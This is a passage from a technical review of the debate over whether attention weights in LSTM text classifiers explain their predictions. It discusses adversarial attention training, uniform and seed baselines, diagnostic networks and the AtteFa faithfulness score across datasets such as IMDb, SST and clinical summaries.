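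Moving the attention this far reduces performance much more on the hospital summaries. At λ = 0.01, the JSD reaches 0.693 on both datasets, but the F1 drops from 0.938 to 0.872 for anaemia and from 0.775 to 0.643 for diabetes. So attention could be shifted moderately with little loss in performance on all four datasets, but a complete shift had such a small effect only on the film reviews and sentences.

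On SST, raising λ by about 1%, from 0.00052 to 0.000525, increases the JSD from 0.150 to 0.514. The TVD stays at 0.036, and the F1 falls only from 0.827 to 0.823. Raising λ further makes little difference. Even at λ = 1, almost two thousand times higher, the F1 is 0.819 and the TVD is 0.039.

Wiegreffe and Pinter don't explain the jump. One possible reason is that the KL term grows faster as more attention moves. Suppose the adversary shifts its attention to a token that had a base weight of 0.001. Moving the first quarter of its attention adds 1.17 to the KL, and moving the last quarter adds 2.29. If each quarter raises the TVD by about the same amount, moving only part of the attention is never the best solution. The best solution is to move none of it below some value of λ and all of it above that value. The climb may be more gradual on IMDb because the increase in TVD varies more from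 one review to the next.

Chance is another possibility, since the results include only one model for each λ, and the JSD on SST falls back to 0.420 at λ = 0.000535 before rising again. Wen and colleagues used the same λ values and got a JSD of 0.316 on SST instead of 0.514, and 0.384 on anaemia instead of 0.481. Their JSDs for IMDb and diabetes were higher than the originals, at 0.482 and 0.464. Their TVDs were between 0.020 and 0.036. The main finding is therefore reproducible, but there is little reason to attach importance to the exact λ at which the attention changes.

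### Reading the curve

Wiegreffe and Pinter plot each adversary as a point, with its JSD on the horizontal axis and its TVD on the vertical axis, and join the points into a curve for each dataset. A convex curve starts out flat and gets steeper, so the attention can move a long way before the predictions change much, which supports Jain and Wallace. A concave curve rises steeply at first and levels off later, so even a small shift of attention changes the predictions a lot. Wiegreffe and Pinter's slides treat this fast rise as support for using attention as a faithful explanation.

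On IMDb, the TVD rises by 0.003 and the JSD by 0.362 between the model with λ = 0 and the one with λ = 0.0008, a slope of about 0.01. The slope is about 0.04 from λ = 0.0008 to λ = 0.001 and about 0.21 from λ = 0.001 to λ = 0.005, so the curve of TVD against JSD is convex.

Most of the curves were convex, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this supports the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. The effect was strongest on SST, where they could raise the JSD almost at will without hurting prediction. This concession is substantial because the alternative weights came from trained models.

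Some of the convexity comes from the measures, though. JSD can't go above 0.693, but the KL term still pulls the attention towards tokens with lower and lower base weights, and the TVD can keep growing. For anaemia, raising λ from 0.004 to 0.01 increases the JSD only from 0.690 to 0.693, but the TVD from 0.074 to 0.086. Points like these make the right-hand end of any curve steep. The curve's height in the middle is probably a better guide to how firmly the attention is fixed than its overall shape.

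The averages can also hide a group of texts that behave differently. Only 319 of the 1,614 diabetes summaries in the test set belong to patients with the disease, so the average TVD mostly reflects the others. At λ = 0.001 the average TVD is only 0.051, but the F1 for detecting diabetes has already dropped from 0.775 to 0.690. When Wiegreffe and Pinter drew separate curves for the two groups, the one for patients with diabetes was nearly concave. They had expected adversaries to be hardest to find in tasks like this, where the model has to detect something that most of the texts don't contain. Jain and Wallace's search also had difficulty finding adversaries for these patients. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that the attention matters for these predictions.

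### The search on the same plot

Wiegreffe and Pinter also plot the result of the earlier search. It lies well below the curve, so for the same JSD the search changed the predictions less than any trained adversary did. They conclude that attention is considerably harder to manipulate than the search suggested.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the search, which accepts only weights that keep the TVD within 0.01. An adversary with λ = 0 already has a TVD of 0.011 on IMDb and 0.032 on SST, so part of the gap between the point and the curve is error from training a second network. If we instead measure how much the TVD rises above its value at λ = 0, the IMDb adversary with a JSD of 0.405 comes much closer to the search. The gap is more convincing at the far right of the plot, where moving nearly all the attention raises the TVD by 0.027 on IMDb and 0.078 on anaemia.

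The review with the "brilliant and moving performances" gets a score above 0.998 from the base model, from the same model with its attention overwritten, and from the trained adversary. In the heatmaps, the search put all the attention on one token, while the trained adversary kept several tokens with weights above 0.1. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as a sign that there is a limit to how far a consistent adversary can move from the base model. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that the model's own attention layer might be unlikely to produce their substitutes. But a single heatmap is weak evidence of such a limit, because the adversaries trained with higher λ reached an average JSD of 0.691 on IMDb and still had an F1 of at least 0.885.

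### Limits of the protocol

All four tasks have two classes, and the previous section's algebra suggests that this makes alternatives easier to find. Wen and colleagues tried the same loss on question answering and on SNLI, which has three classes, and couldn't produce different attention. Attention may be harder to change in these tasks, or the training method may just not suit them, and we can't tell which from this result.

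It did work on their three other two-class tasks. On the world and business news, attention changed greatly while the predictions barely changed, with a JSD of 0.664 and a TVD of 0.009. Wiegreffe and Pinter had left this dataset out because attention adds so little to the predictions. An analysis by Tutek and Šnajder suggests that attention can move freely here because the hidden state of almost any token gives the right answer with confidence. They passed each hidden state through the output layer on its own, as if it had all the attention. In their ordinary LSTM for the news articles, the average prediction probability from a single hidden state was 0.887, where 0.5 would mean undecided.

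The results therefore also depend on the encoder. Tutek and Šnajder trained LSTMs with an extra task, predicting hidden words from their context, so that each hidden state would keep more information about its own word. They trained adversaries against models with and without this task (they give the loss with JSD in place of KL). With one exception on the diabetes data, attention was harder to move in the models with the extra task, in that the same JSD came with a higher TVD. Perhaps attention was easy to move in the 2019 work mainly because of the LSTMs, which were not trained to keep information about each word separate, rather than because of attention itself.

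Even so, they drew few conclusions from the experiment. They say that unless you know which words would be a reasonable explanation of a given text, you can't tell from a high JSD whether the adversary has found another good explanation or a misleading one.

The KL term makes misleading explanations more likely. It is largest when the adversary attends to tokens that the base model ignored, and a reasonable base model ignores words like "was", so the loss pushes the adversary towards attention that looks absurd. Limiting the attention term might produce alternatives that are less extreme but more sensible. Those would be more worrying for a user, who could not tell that the explanation could have been different.

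A smaller problem is how Wiegreffe and Pinter chose the final version of each adversary. They trained for 80 rounds (epochs) on SST and 40 on the other datasets, and kept the version with the lowest loss on the test set, which they also used for the reported results. Researchers normally choose on a separate set of texts, so that a chance fit to the test texts doesn't count as success. Choosing on the test set favours versions that happen to combine a low TVD with different attention on those texts, so if anything it makes attention look easier to change than it is.

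## Testing the adversary's attention against standard attention

On IMDb, an adversary can attend to very different tokens from the base model and still classify the reviews equally well. The two models' predictions hardly differ, so they can't show whether the adversary's attention is as good an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore checked whether the models need learned attention at all, measured how much attention varies between ordinary training runs, and gave the adversary's attention weights to a simple classifier to see whether it could use them.

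### Uniform weights

If a model does just as well without learned attention, there is little for its attention to explain. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a version of their LSTM model that gives each of the n tokens in a text a fixed weight of 1/n. The encoder and the output layer learn as usual, but the output layer receives a plain average of the hidden states.

Tutek and Šnajder ran a superficially similar experiment, but they trained their models with ordinary attention and switched to uniform weights only afterwards. The last column of the table shows how much F1 dropped after the switch, averaged over five runs.

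| Dataset | F1, learned weights | F1, uniform weights from the start | Difference | F1 lost when uniform weights come in after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 | all of it |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 | 0.216 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 | 0.100 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 | 0.028 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 | 0.098 |
| World or business news | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 | 0.023 |

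On SST and the two news datasets, learned attention added less than 0.01 to the F1. Wiegreffe and Pinter comment that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and leave both news datasets out of their later experiments, but keep SST as a borderline case. Learned attention added 0.009 on SST, only slightly more than the 0.008 it added on the hockey and baseball posts, one of the datasets they left out. The hockey and baseball test set has only 334 posts, so 0.008 is about three posts.

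Leaving these datasets out makes sense if the aim is to study attention where a model needs it, but it also removes cases that favour Jain and Wallace. One is the world and business news dataset, where Wen and colleagues later moved most of the attention with almost no loss in performance. Anyone who publishes a heatmap without first running the uniform baseline could be using a dataset like that.

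The baseline also shows only whether some model can manage without learned attention, but what matters for explanation is whether the base model can. On the hockey and baseball posts, training with uniform weights lowers the score by 0.008, but imposing them after training lowers it by 0.098. This is probably because an encoder trained with uniform weights learns to make every hidden state useful, while one trained alongside attention can leave some of them uninformative. So the base model for these posts probably relies on its attention, even though another model could do without it. On Diabetes, Tutek and Šnajder got an F1 of 0 after every change to the weights, so the altered model didn't correctly identify any patients with the disease.

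How much the weights matter also depends on the encoder. When Tutek and Šnajder used three LSTM layers instead of one, imposing uniform weights did not lower the score on either news dataset, and lowered it by 0.007 on SST and 0.012 on IMDb. They consider these results far from conclusive, but the results are what one would expect if the extra layers spread the same information over more of the hidden states.

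All six tasks classify a single text, and attention may matter less there than in other tasks. Bastings and Filippova, citing Vashishth and colleagues, point out that uniform weights do serious damage in machine translation, whereas even random weights do little in text classification. In *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the debate, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) report Vashishth and colleagues' view that attention over a single text works like a gate, controlling how much of each hidden state gets through, and that its weights don't explain the model's reasoning. With pairs of texts, altering the weights hurts performance and attention looks more like an explanation. The Diabetes result doesn't fit this division very well, because it comes from single texts but the predictions collapse when the weights change.

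### Eight random seeds

Training starts from random parameters determined by a number called the seed, so two runs on the same data with different seeds produce different models with somewhat different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their seeds. They trained these models on the correct labels, with no reward for unusual attention.

For each test text, they recorded the largest JSD from the base model's attention and plotted the results by class, in the same format Jain and Wallace used for their search. The largest value exaggerates how far apart two typical runs are, but the comparison is reasonable because the search also recorded its largest JSD for each text.

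Attention hardly depended on the seed on SST, but on Diabetes it varied a great deal for patients without the disease, who make up 80% of the test set. A plausible reason is that few words clearly indicate the absence of diabetes, so the attention can settle almost anywhere.

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the very different weights the search found for these patients are less impressive than they seem, because ordinary retraining also produces very different weights. This is a fair criticism of the search, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use the heatmaps. If the heatmap for a patient without diabetes depends on the seed, retraining can produce a different one without any adversarial search. Each heatmap may still accurately describe the model it came from, but a doctor shouldn't treat it as information about the patient.

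Ordinary training reliably arrives at much the same attention on SST across seeds, but the predictions don't depend on it, since SST is also the dataset on which the adversaries could change their attention most freely. Stability across seeds can't rule out other solutions, because none of the eight models was trained to find one.

One objection to the adversarial training is Tutek and Šnajder's suspicion that an adversary's attention stays close to the base model's because it has to imitate the base model's mistakes. The eight models trained with different seeds didn't have to imitate anything, but their attention on SST was still similar. So imitation can't be the only reason attention stays similar on SST.

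### A classifier that has to use another model's attention

Neither comparison shows whether the adversary attends to anything useful. To test this, Wiegreffe and Pinter built a diagnostic network, a simple classifier that processes each word separately. They replaced the LSTM and the part that computes attention weights with one small layer.

1. The network looks up the embedding xᵢ of each word.
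2. It passes every embedding through the same layer: uᵢ = tanh(A xᵢ + b). Unlike an LSTM's hidden state, uᵢ depends only on word i.
3. It averages the results using weights from outside, called guide weights: c = g₁u₁ + g₂u₂ + … + gₙuₙ.
4. An output layer turns c into a prediction.

The network learns the matrix A, the vector b and the output layer from texts with correct labels. The guide weights differ from text to text, but the network can't change them, either in training or in testing. There are four versions:

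- With uniform guide weights, every word counts equally.
- In the self-trained version, the network learns its own attention weights along with everything else. (This is the averaging encoder that Jain and Wallace used.)
- With base guide weights, the network uses the attention weights that the ordinary LSTM model computed for each text.
- With adversarial guide weights, it uses those of an adversary trained with λ = 0.001.

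The reviews "a dull film" and "a great film" show why the guide matters. With guide weights of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the averages for the two reviews differ by 0.8 × (u_great − u_dull). With weights of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), they differ by only 0.1 × (u_great − u_dull), because most of the average comes from "a", which is in both reviews. The network can partly make up for this by giving small differences a larger effect on the score, but in real reviews that also amplifies differences unrelated to sentiment. If the guide gives "dull" and "great" a weight of zero, the two averages are the same, so the network has no difference to amplify.

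Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that if the adversary's attention is a genuine alternative to the base model's, it should be equally useful as a guide. These are the F1 scores of the diagnostic network:

| Guide weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Self-trained | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Base LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
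| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the network performed better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, and better with those than with uniform weights. On IMDb, its F1 with the LSTM's weights was 0.905, about the same as the 0.902 of the LSTM model that supplied them and higher than the 0.879 of the LSTM model with uniform attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as a sign that attention matters more on these datasets than the choice between an LSTM and a word-by-word layer.

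On SST, the first three guides' scores are within 0.012 of one another, or about 20 sentences out of 1,725. Each guide has only one score, so their order could be partly luck. The network guided by the adversary reached an F1 of only 0.592, which is too low to be luck, since a classifier that labeled every sentence positive would get 0.67.

On IMDb, the adversary's weights also did worse than uniform weights. On Diabetes they did better than uniform weights, with 0.503 against 0.404, but still much worse than the base model's. Wiegreffe and Pinter describe adversarial weights as "usually completely incapable" of guiding the network usefully. This description fits the results for the sentences and film reviews, but not for either set of hospital summaries.

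### The exception

On Anaemia, the adversary's weights were as good a guide as the base model's, scoring 0.932 and 0.931 respectively. Wiegreffe and Pinter explain that most of the patients have chronic anaemia, the positive class, and that their summaries probably contain a few telling words that an adversary can't easily avoid. As a result, the Anaemia adversary stayed closer to the base model than the other adversaries did, with a JSD of about 0.58, compared with more than 0.61 for each of the others.

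But a JSD of 0.58 does not mean the two attention distributions are close. If we again assume that attention moves only onto tokens that had none before, it corresponds to moving 83% of the attention, compared with 89% on IMDb. There also can't be a large group of chronic patients whose attention did not move, because even if the JSD were at its maximum of 0.693 for all 460 acute patients, the average for the 802 chronic patients would still have to be about 0.51.

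This adversary's own F1 was 0.938, the same as the base model's, even though it attended to mostly different positions. It also passed the test that Wiegreffe and Pinter had set for a genuine alternative. The summaries are very long, and perhaps they mention the condition and its treatment in enough places for two models to rely on different ones. One dataset out of four is a substantial exception to the rule that adversarial attention is useless.

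### Why the other adversaries failed

Wiegreffe and Pinter used λ = 0.001 for all the adversaries in this diagnostic test, although the ones they selected as their best had lower values, from 0.0002 to 0.0008. The table shows how the λ = 0.001 adversaries themselves performed.

| | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 of the base model | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| F1 of the adversary, λ = 0.001 | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
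| JSD between their attention | 0.646 | 0.576 | 0.623 | 0.615 |

On Diabetes, the adversary had become a noticeably worse classifier, and its attention was, unsurprisingly, a worse guide. The adversary with λ = 0.0002, which matched the base model's F1, would have been a better test. On IMDb and SST, the adversaries still classified well. The IMDb result is the most striking, because the same attention weights give an F1 of 0.905 in the adversary and 0.700 in the diagnostic network.

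The simplest explanation for that gap is the LSTM. The adversary applies its weights to hidden states, but the diagnostic network applies them to single words. If the adversary attends to a full stop whose hidden state sums up the review, the same weights give the diagnostic network only the full stop, which is uninformative. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) notes that recurrent connections let information flow easily to neighbouring hidden states, and the measurements by Wen and colleagues suggest that in adversaries it ends up in the hidden states that receive attention. So the low score doesn't show that the adversary's attention misrepresents the adversary, because it may reflect only that the information had moved.

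Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020) warn in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* that this mixing can make a heatmap misleading. Yet their conference slides give three requirements for attention to be a faithful explanation, one of which is that its weights should work without context. An accurate weight on a full stop that summarises the review would fail this requirement.

The requirement is easier to defend as a test of heatmaps. A heatmap shades words by their attention weights, and readers will assume that the shaded words are informative. This assumption holds up well for the base model on IMDb but not for the adversary. The base model's result wasn't obvious beforehand, because an LSTM can mix a lot of information across words. The diagnostic network gives strong evidence that the two heatmaps are not equally good as maps of informative words.

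The base model attends to informative words and the IMDb adversary mostly doesn't, so they probably arrive at their scores in different ways. If so, each heatmap could be faithful to its own model. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the use of adversaries to the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, equal predictions with different attention would prove that attention doesn't reflect the reasoning, but the assumption is false here if the two models reason differently.

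### Useful for the label, or faithful to the model

The diagnostic network learns from correct labels, and its F1 measures how well it predicts them. A faithful explanation should reflect what the model did, including when the model was wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human-provided labels to test faithfulness, because explanations then score well for fitting what the model should have done.

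A model might wrongly learn to treat "war" as a sign of a bad film, and so classify the review "a wonderful film about the war" as negative. An accurate heatmap would highlight "war", which doesn't help the diagnostic network predict the correct label. A false heatmap that highlighted "wonderful" would help more and earn a higher score. Training and scoring the network on the base model's predictions instead of the correct labels could avoid this, though the network's input would still be words rather than hidden states.

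Wiegreffe and Pinter say the weights contain some measure of word importance that doesn't depend on the model; they don't claim that the diagnostic measures faithfulness to a particular model. A review, *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), likewise takes the result as proof that attention provides meaningful "model-agnostic explanations". This is an odd argument for faithfulness, because a faithful explanation has to depend on the model. Someone who had never seen the LSTM could underline the opinion words in each review, and that could also be an excellent guide to word importance.

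A good score doesn't quite prove that the weights reflect word importance either. The diagnostic network doesn't have access to a word's context, but the LSTM that computed its guide weights did. In "not a good film", the LSTM can give "good" less weight because it has already processed "not". The self-trained network can't do this, since it scores each word separately. Some of the LSTM's advantage as a guide may therefore come from information about context in its weights.

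In an extreme case, the weights could reveal the label. Suppose an LSTM attended only to a comma in every positive review and only to a full stop in every negative one. The diagnostic network would learn that commas mean "positive" and would score as well as the LSTM, although neither punctuation mark has anything to do with the quality of the film. There's no sign that the base models did anything like this. Comparing the guided network's top-weighted words with the self-trained network's would be a simple check.

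### Can adversaries "hack" attention?

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention learns something meaningful about how words relate to the prediction, and that this "cannot be easily 'hacked' adversarially". These two claims rest on different evidence.

The first half doesn't depend on the adversaries. The LSTM's weights guided a separately trained network better than uniform weights or weights that network learned itself, with a clear margin on Diabetes and IMDb. Arbitrary weights wouldn't do that, so even if some of the advantage comes from context, the LSTM's weights evidently carry information about which words matter for the task.

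The second half is weaker, because nobody trained an adversary to score well on the diagnostic. The adversary's loss function doesn't reward it for attending to useful words, and the KL term pushes it towards words that the base model ignored. If the base model mostly attends to useful words, as the diagnostic suggests, we should expect the adversary's weights to be a poor guide.

A proper attempt would add a third term to the loss:

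TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b) + μ × (the error of a diagnostic network guided by α_a),

where μ sets how much the adversary cares about being a good guide. It could then look for words that are informative but that the base model happened not to use. A film review often expresses its verdict more than once, so this may well be possible. If adversaries trained in this way still failed the diagnostic, that would be real evidence that trained attention is hard to replace. If they passed, each dataset would have two good sets of words and no way to choose between them by prediction or by usefulness.

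There are already signs that the second outcome is possible. The Anaemia adversary passed without any such term in its loss, and on SST, uniform weights come close to passing. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's plot of attention distance against prediction distance, the uniform model lies below the curve of trained adversaries, meaning it preserves the predictions better than they do for the same change in attention. Used as a guide, uniform weights score 0.812, which is 0.012 less than the base model's. So on SST a set of weights can be nearly as useful as the base model's without resembling them, though a heatmap that shades every word equally isn't much of a rival explanation.

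Wiegreffe and Pinter's conference poster separates the two issues better than their paper's conclusion does. It recommends using guides to judge how words relate to the output and adversaries to find out whether an explanation is the only one. On this reading, an adversary's failure as a guide is evidence only about the quality of that one alternative, and a better one may still exist.

### Criticism and defence

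Later authors often oversimplify these results. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, for example, says that uniform attention performed as well as learned attention, but this was true for only half of the datasets. It also says that attention varied little between seeds, which was true for SST but not for Diabetes patients without the disease. Brauwers and Frasincar say that adversarial weights perform less reliably than learned ones, and conclude that Jain and Wallace haven't proved attention unsuitable for explanation. Their conclusion seems right, but the adversarial weights performed badly only in the diagnostic network, and mostly performed well in the adversaries themselves.

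Tutek and Šnajder accept part of the defence, agreeing that it isn't necessarily a problem if a model's decisions survive a change of weights that training would be unlikely to produce. But they prefer models whose decisions are fragile, because fewer alternative explanations then fit each decision. They made their models more fragile by training the hidden states to stay close to the embeddings of their own words. On IMDb, imposing uniform weights after this training lowered F1 by 0.562, compared with 0.100 without it. The training itself lowered F1 with the learned weights only from 0.883 to 0.871. It addresses the cause of the problem by making weights on hidden states closer to weights on words. They still don't regard the result as foolproof, and would like to see tests on datasets in which people have marked the words relevant to the decision.

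Bastings and Filippova think the effort to defend attention as an explanation is misplaced. They observe that researchers usually want to tell a developer which words mattered most for a prediction, and saliency methods are designed to do that. One such method multiplies the gradient of the output with respect to each word's embedding by the embedding. This takes into account the whole calculation from the words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes a single step after the encoder has already mixed information from different words. Attention isn't much more convenient either, since computing the gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network. They still think the role of attention inside models is worth studying, and that attention may be a useful explanation for other users and purposes.

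Bibal and colleagues give two replies. The first is that models already learn attention to improve their performance, so it would be handy if attention could also explain them without an extra tool. That is a reason to hope that attention is faithful, but it isn't evidence. The second reply is stronger: the debate has led researchers to develop models whose attention is a better explanation. The more fragile models of Tutek and Šnajder are an example of such models.

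The survey also gives a reason not to treat saliency methods as the standard for attention. Bibal and colleagues cite a comparison by Neely and colleagues in which several established explanation methods, including gradient-based ones, agreed only slightly with one another. A developer who uses saliency instead of attention therefore still has to decide which saliency method to trust.

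## Later tests of attention: a single score, planted words and language models

The 2019 adversaries produced a curve for each dataset, which is hard to compare across models. Amini and Kosseim wanted a single number for how faithful a model's attention is, and called it AtteFa, for attention faithfulness. Using JSD instead of KL let them put both parts of the loss on a scale from 0 to 1, without the λ that Wiegreffe and Pinter needed. For a single text, their loss is

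TVD / 0.5 − JSD / 0.693,

where 0.5 is the largest possible TVD for a model with one output score. They train the adversary once with this loss, then average its TVD and JSD over the test texts and calculate

AtteFa = (TVD / 0.5) / (JSD / 0.693), with a maximum of 1.

An AtteFa score near 0 means that the attention moved a lot while the predictions hardly changed, which the paper interprets as unfaithful attention. On Diabetes, the LSTM adversary had a TVD of 0.018 and a JSD of 0.693. Dividing the TVD by 0.5 gives 0.036, and dividing the JSD by 0.693 gives 1, so AtteFa is about 0.036 (0.037 with unrounded inputs).

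When a model has one output score, TVD is half the change in that score, so TVD / 0.5 is the change itself. If the attention has moved completely, AtteFa is therefore the average change in the model's output. The attention usually does move completely, because a full shift counts as much in the loss as reversing every prediction.

For IMDb, the LSTM result closely matches the far end of the 2019 curve, with a JSD of 0.691 and a TVD of 0.038. But on Diabetes, Wiegreffe and Pinter's F1 dropped sharply when the attention moved completely, while Amini and Kosseim's fell only from 0.733 to 0.729. Amini and Kosseim think this is mainly because they couldn't reproduce the original, better base model. Perhaps theirs had never learned to rely on the few telling words. Diabetes had been the best evidence for attention, but it looks less exceptional with a slightly different base model.

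### Texts with a known number of informative words

Amini and Kosseim expected attention to be more faithful when few words are informative, since the model would have no other informative words to attend to. To test this, they generated equal numbers of positive and negative texts, each 50 to 100 tokens long. Each text contained a set number of words from a list of positive or negative words, and all the remaining tokens were the word "something". For each dataset, they trained nine adversaries for an LSTM and nine for a word-by-word encoder. The table shows the averages.

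| Informative words | Word-by-word: F1 | TVD | JSD | AtteFa | LSTM: F1 | TVD | AtteFa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.221 | 0.231 | 0.393 | 0.815 | 0.947 | 0.015 | 0.030 |
| 2 | 0.221 | 0.246 | 0.670 | 0.509 | 0.977 | 0.016 | 0.033 |
| 5 | 0.147 | 0.247 | 0.686 | 0.499 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.147 | 0.249 | 0.686 | 0.503 | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 25% | 0.465 | 0.135 | 0.689 | 0.272 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
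| 50% | 0.751 | 0.099 | 0.691 | 0.198 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| 75% | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.691 | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.690 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

In the LSTM test with one informative word, the JSD was 0.693, so the base model and the adversary attended to entirely different tokens. At most one of them can have attended to the informative word. The other must have classified the texts from hidden states at the word "something", and it was still right nearly every time. Of the 2019 results, this one shows most clearly that attention to a hidden state is not the same as attention to the word at that position.

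With the word-by-word encoder, AtteFa falls from 0.82 to almost 0 as informative words become more common, which Amini and Kosseim predicted. But the low scores at the bottom of the table hardly suggest unfaithful attention. If every word in a text is positive, one model can attend to "wonderful" and another to "great", and each heatmap correctly shows a word its model used. The score is near 0 only because more than one heatmap is possible. AtteFa therefore measures how unique the attention is more than how faithful it is.

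The high scores have a different problem. The adversaries had stopped working, and each one seems to have given every text the same label. In all 36 word-by-word runs with 1, 2, 5 or 10 informative words, the F1 was either 0.000 or 0.662. These are close to the scores for calling every text negative, which gives 0, or every text positive, which gives about 0.667 when half of them are positive.

That also explains why so many scores are close to 0.5. If the base model is confident and right, its outputs are near 0 for half the texts and near 1 for the other half. An adversary that always outputs 0.3 is off by 0.3 on the first half and 0.7 on the second, which averages 0.5. Any other constant gives the same average. Such an adversary therefore scores about 0.5, not 1, once the attention has moved completely.

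The score of 0.82 is higher only because the JSD is lower. A word-by-word encoder gives every "something" in a text the same weight, so with one informative word the adversary can only shift attention between that word and the filler as a whole. We'd expect a JSD of 0.393 if the base model had left about a quarter of its attention on the filler and the adversary moved the rest onto it. Amini and Kosseim suggest that the score falls short of 1 partly because the base model didn't focus fully on the informative word. If this reconstruction of the attention shift is right, more focus on that word would instead have lowered the score towards 0.5.

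The loss can even favor an adversary that gives the same answer for every text. Suppose a text has two informative words, each with half of the base model's attention. An adversary that attends to only one of them could keep the base model's prediction. The JSD would be 0.216, which is 31% of its maximum, and the loss would be 0 − 0.31 = −0.31. An adversary that moves all its attention to the filler and gives a constant answer has a lower loss, about 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

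With ten equally weighted informative words, attending to just one would give a loss of −0.76, so keeping the prediction should give a lower loss than losing it. None of the nine runs found such a solution, so the search probably failed. The runs with 25% informative words make this more likely. Four of those nine runs kept an F1 of 1.000 and had scores below 0.005. The other five collapsed and had scores between 0.47 and 0.50, so the average of 0.27 isn't close to the score of any run.

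### The score on real texts

Amini and Kosseim also calculated AtteFa for six of the earlier datasets.

| Dataset | LSTM: F1, base and adversary | AtteFa | Word-by-word: F1, base and adversary | AtteFa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.733, 0.729 | 0.037 | 0.665, 0.134 | 0.295 |
| Anaemia | 0.935, 0.901 | 0.116 | 0.915, 0.832 | 0.186 |
| SST | 0.830, 0.823 | 0.076 | 0.816, 0.605 | 0.365 |
| IMDb | 0.908, 0.889 | 0.077 | 0.882, 0.158 | 0.383 |
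| World or business news | 0.959, 0.958 | 0.014 | 0.956, 0.610 | 0.356 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.935, 0.865 | 0.093 | 0.878, 0.340 | 0.444 |

The word-by-word adversaries score higher on every dataset because their predictions changed more. (The paper's discussion mistakenly gives them the lower TVD.) The encoders clearly differ, and Amini and Kosseim argue convincingly that this is because an LSTM can move information to other positions and a word-by-word encoder can't.

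They are less convincing when they conclude that attention in the word-by-word models isn't very faithful either. They base this on scores lower than those for texts with 1 to 10 informative words, and infer that real texts must contain many informative words for attention to choose from. But an adversary with an F1 of 0.158 on IMDb can no longer classify reviews, so it hasn't found other informative words.

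The scores aren't comparable between datasets either. Two of the Diabetes runs detected almost no patients with the disease, with F1 scores of 0.000 and 0.006, yet their AtteFa was only about 0.31. Always predicting "no diabetes" comes close to the base model's output for most patients, so failing completely affects the score less there than on a balanced dataset.

Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. A low score with a good F1 proves that a model with very different attention can make nearly the same predictions. A high score may mean that no such model exists, or only that the training run didn't find one. Amini and Kosseim acknowledge that the metric is noisy and suggest looking for alternatives that take the base model's performance into account.

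### Measuring attention to words that must matter

Amini and Kosseim knew which words were informative, but their score doesn't include this information. It only compares two models' attention, so it still has the problem that Tutek and Šnajder saw in JSD. An experiment in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) avoids this problem by directly measuring how much attention goes to words the model has to use.

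The experimenters randomly labeled 12,000 beer reviews positive or negative, so that nothing in the original text could predict the label. They then changed every article to "the" in the reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. On these reviews they trained a BiLSTM with attention, closely following Wiegreffe and Pinter's design. It classified over 97% of the reviews correctly, which it could only do by using the articles.

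Articles made up 7.9% of the words. They received 8.6% of the attention in the first run and an average of 10.3% over eleven runs, so someone looking at the heatmaps would have had little chance of discovering what the model had learned.

In another version, only the articles in the first half of each review matched the label. Those in the second half were also all "a" or all "the", but chosen at random. Across eleven runs, the informative articles received an average of 15.9% of the attention, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. One of the trained models put almost all its attention on them, and testing that model alone would have made attention look like an excellent explanation. When the experimenters made the articles in the second half informative instead, those articles received 12.0% of the attention, and the uninformative ones in the first half received about as much.

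These models had LSTM encoders, so their attention may still have been faithful to the hidden states. The experimenters recommend testing any explanation method before relying on it, by training a model that must use a known feature and checking that the method finds it.

### Different kinds of attention

Wen and colleagues also compared the correlation between attention and information about the output for three kinds of attention. Averaged over all datasets and encoders, it was 0.80 for additive attention (the kind used in most of the experiments so far), 0.74 for a version with more layers, and 0.45 for dot-product attention. For additive attention with a BiLSTM, it was 0.92.

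They trained adversaries only for that last combination, so we can't assume the other kinds of attention would also show small losses under adversarial training. The correlation also describes a whole test set, so it can be high even if the heatmaps for some texts are misleading.

Wen and colleagues tested whether the attention layer adapts to where the encoder puts information or the encoder adapts to the attention weights, by freezing one part of the model and retraining the other. When they froze the hidden states and trained a new attention layer, the correlation stayed the same or rose slightly. When they fixed the attention weights and retrained the encoder, the correlation, which can be negative, fell on every dataset, by 0.16 on IMDb and by more than 1 on several others. The encoder evidently doesn't just move the best information to wherever the weights are. Both parts of an adversary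 can learn, so perhaps the encoder spreads the information out and the attention layer then picks good positions among those that the base model ignored.

The match was also poorer when the weights were nearly equal. Replacing softmax with a function that tends to produce more uneven weights raised the correlation, or left it unchanged, in 85 of 99 models. The ranking of two words with similar shading is therefore not very informative.

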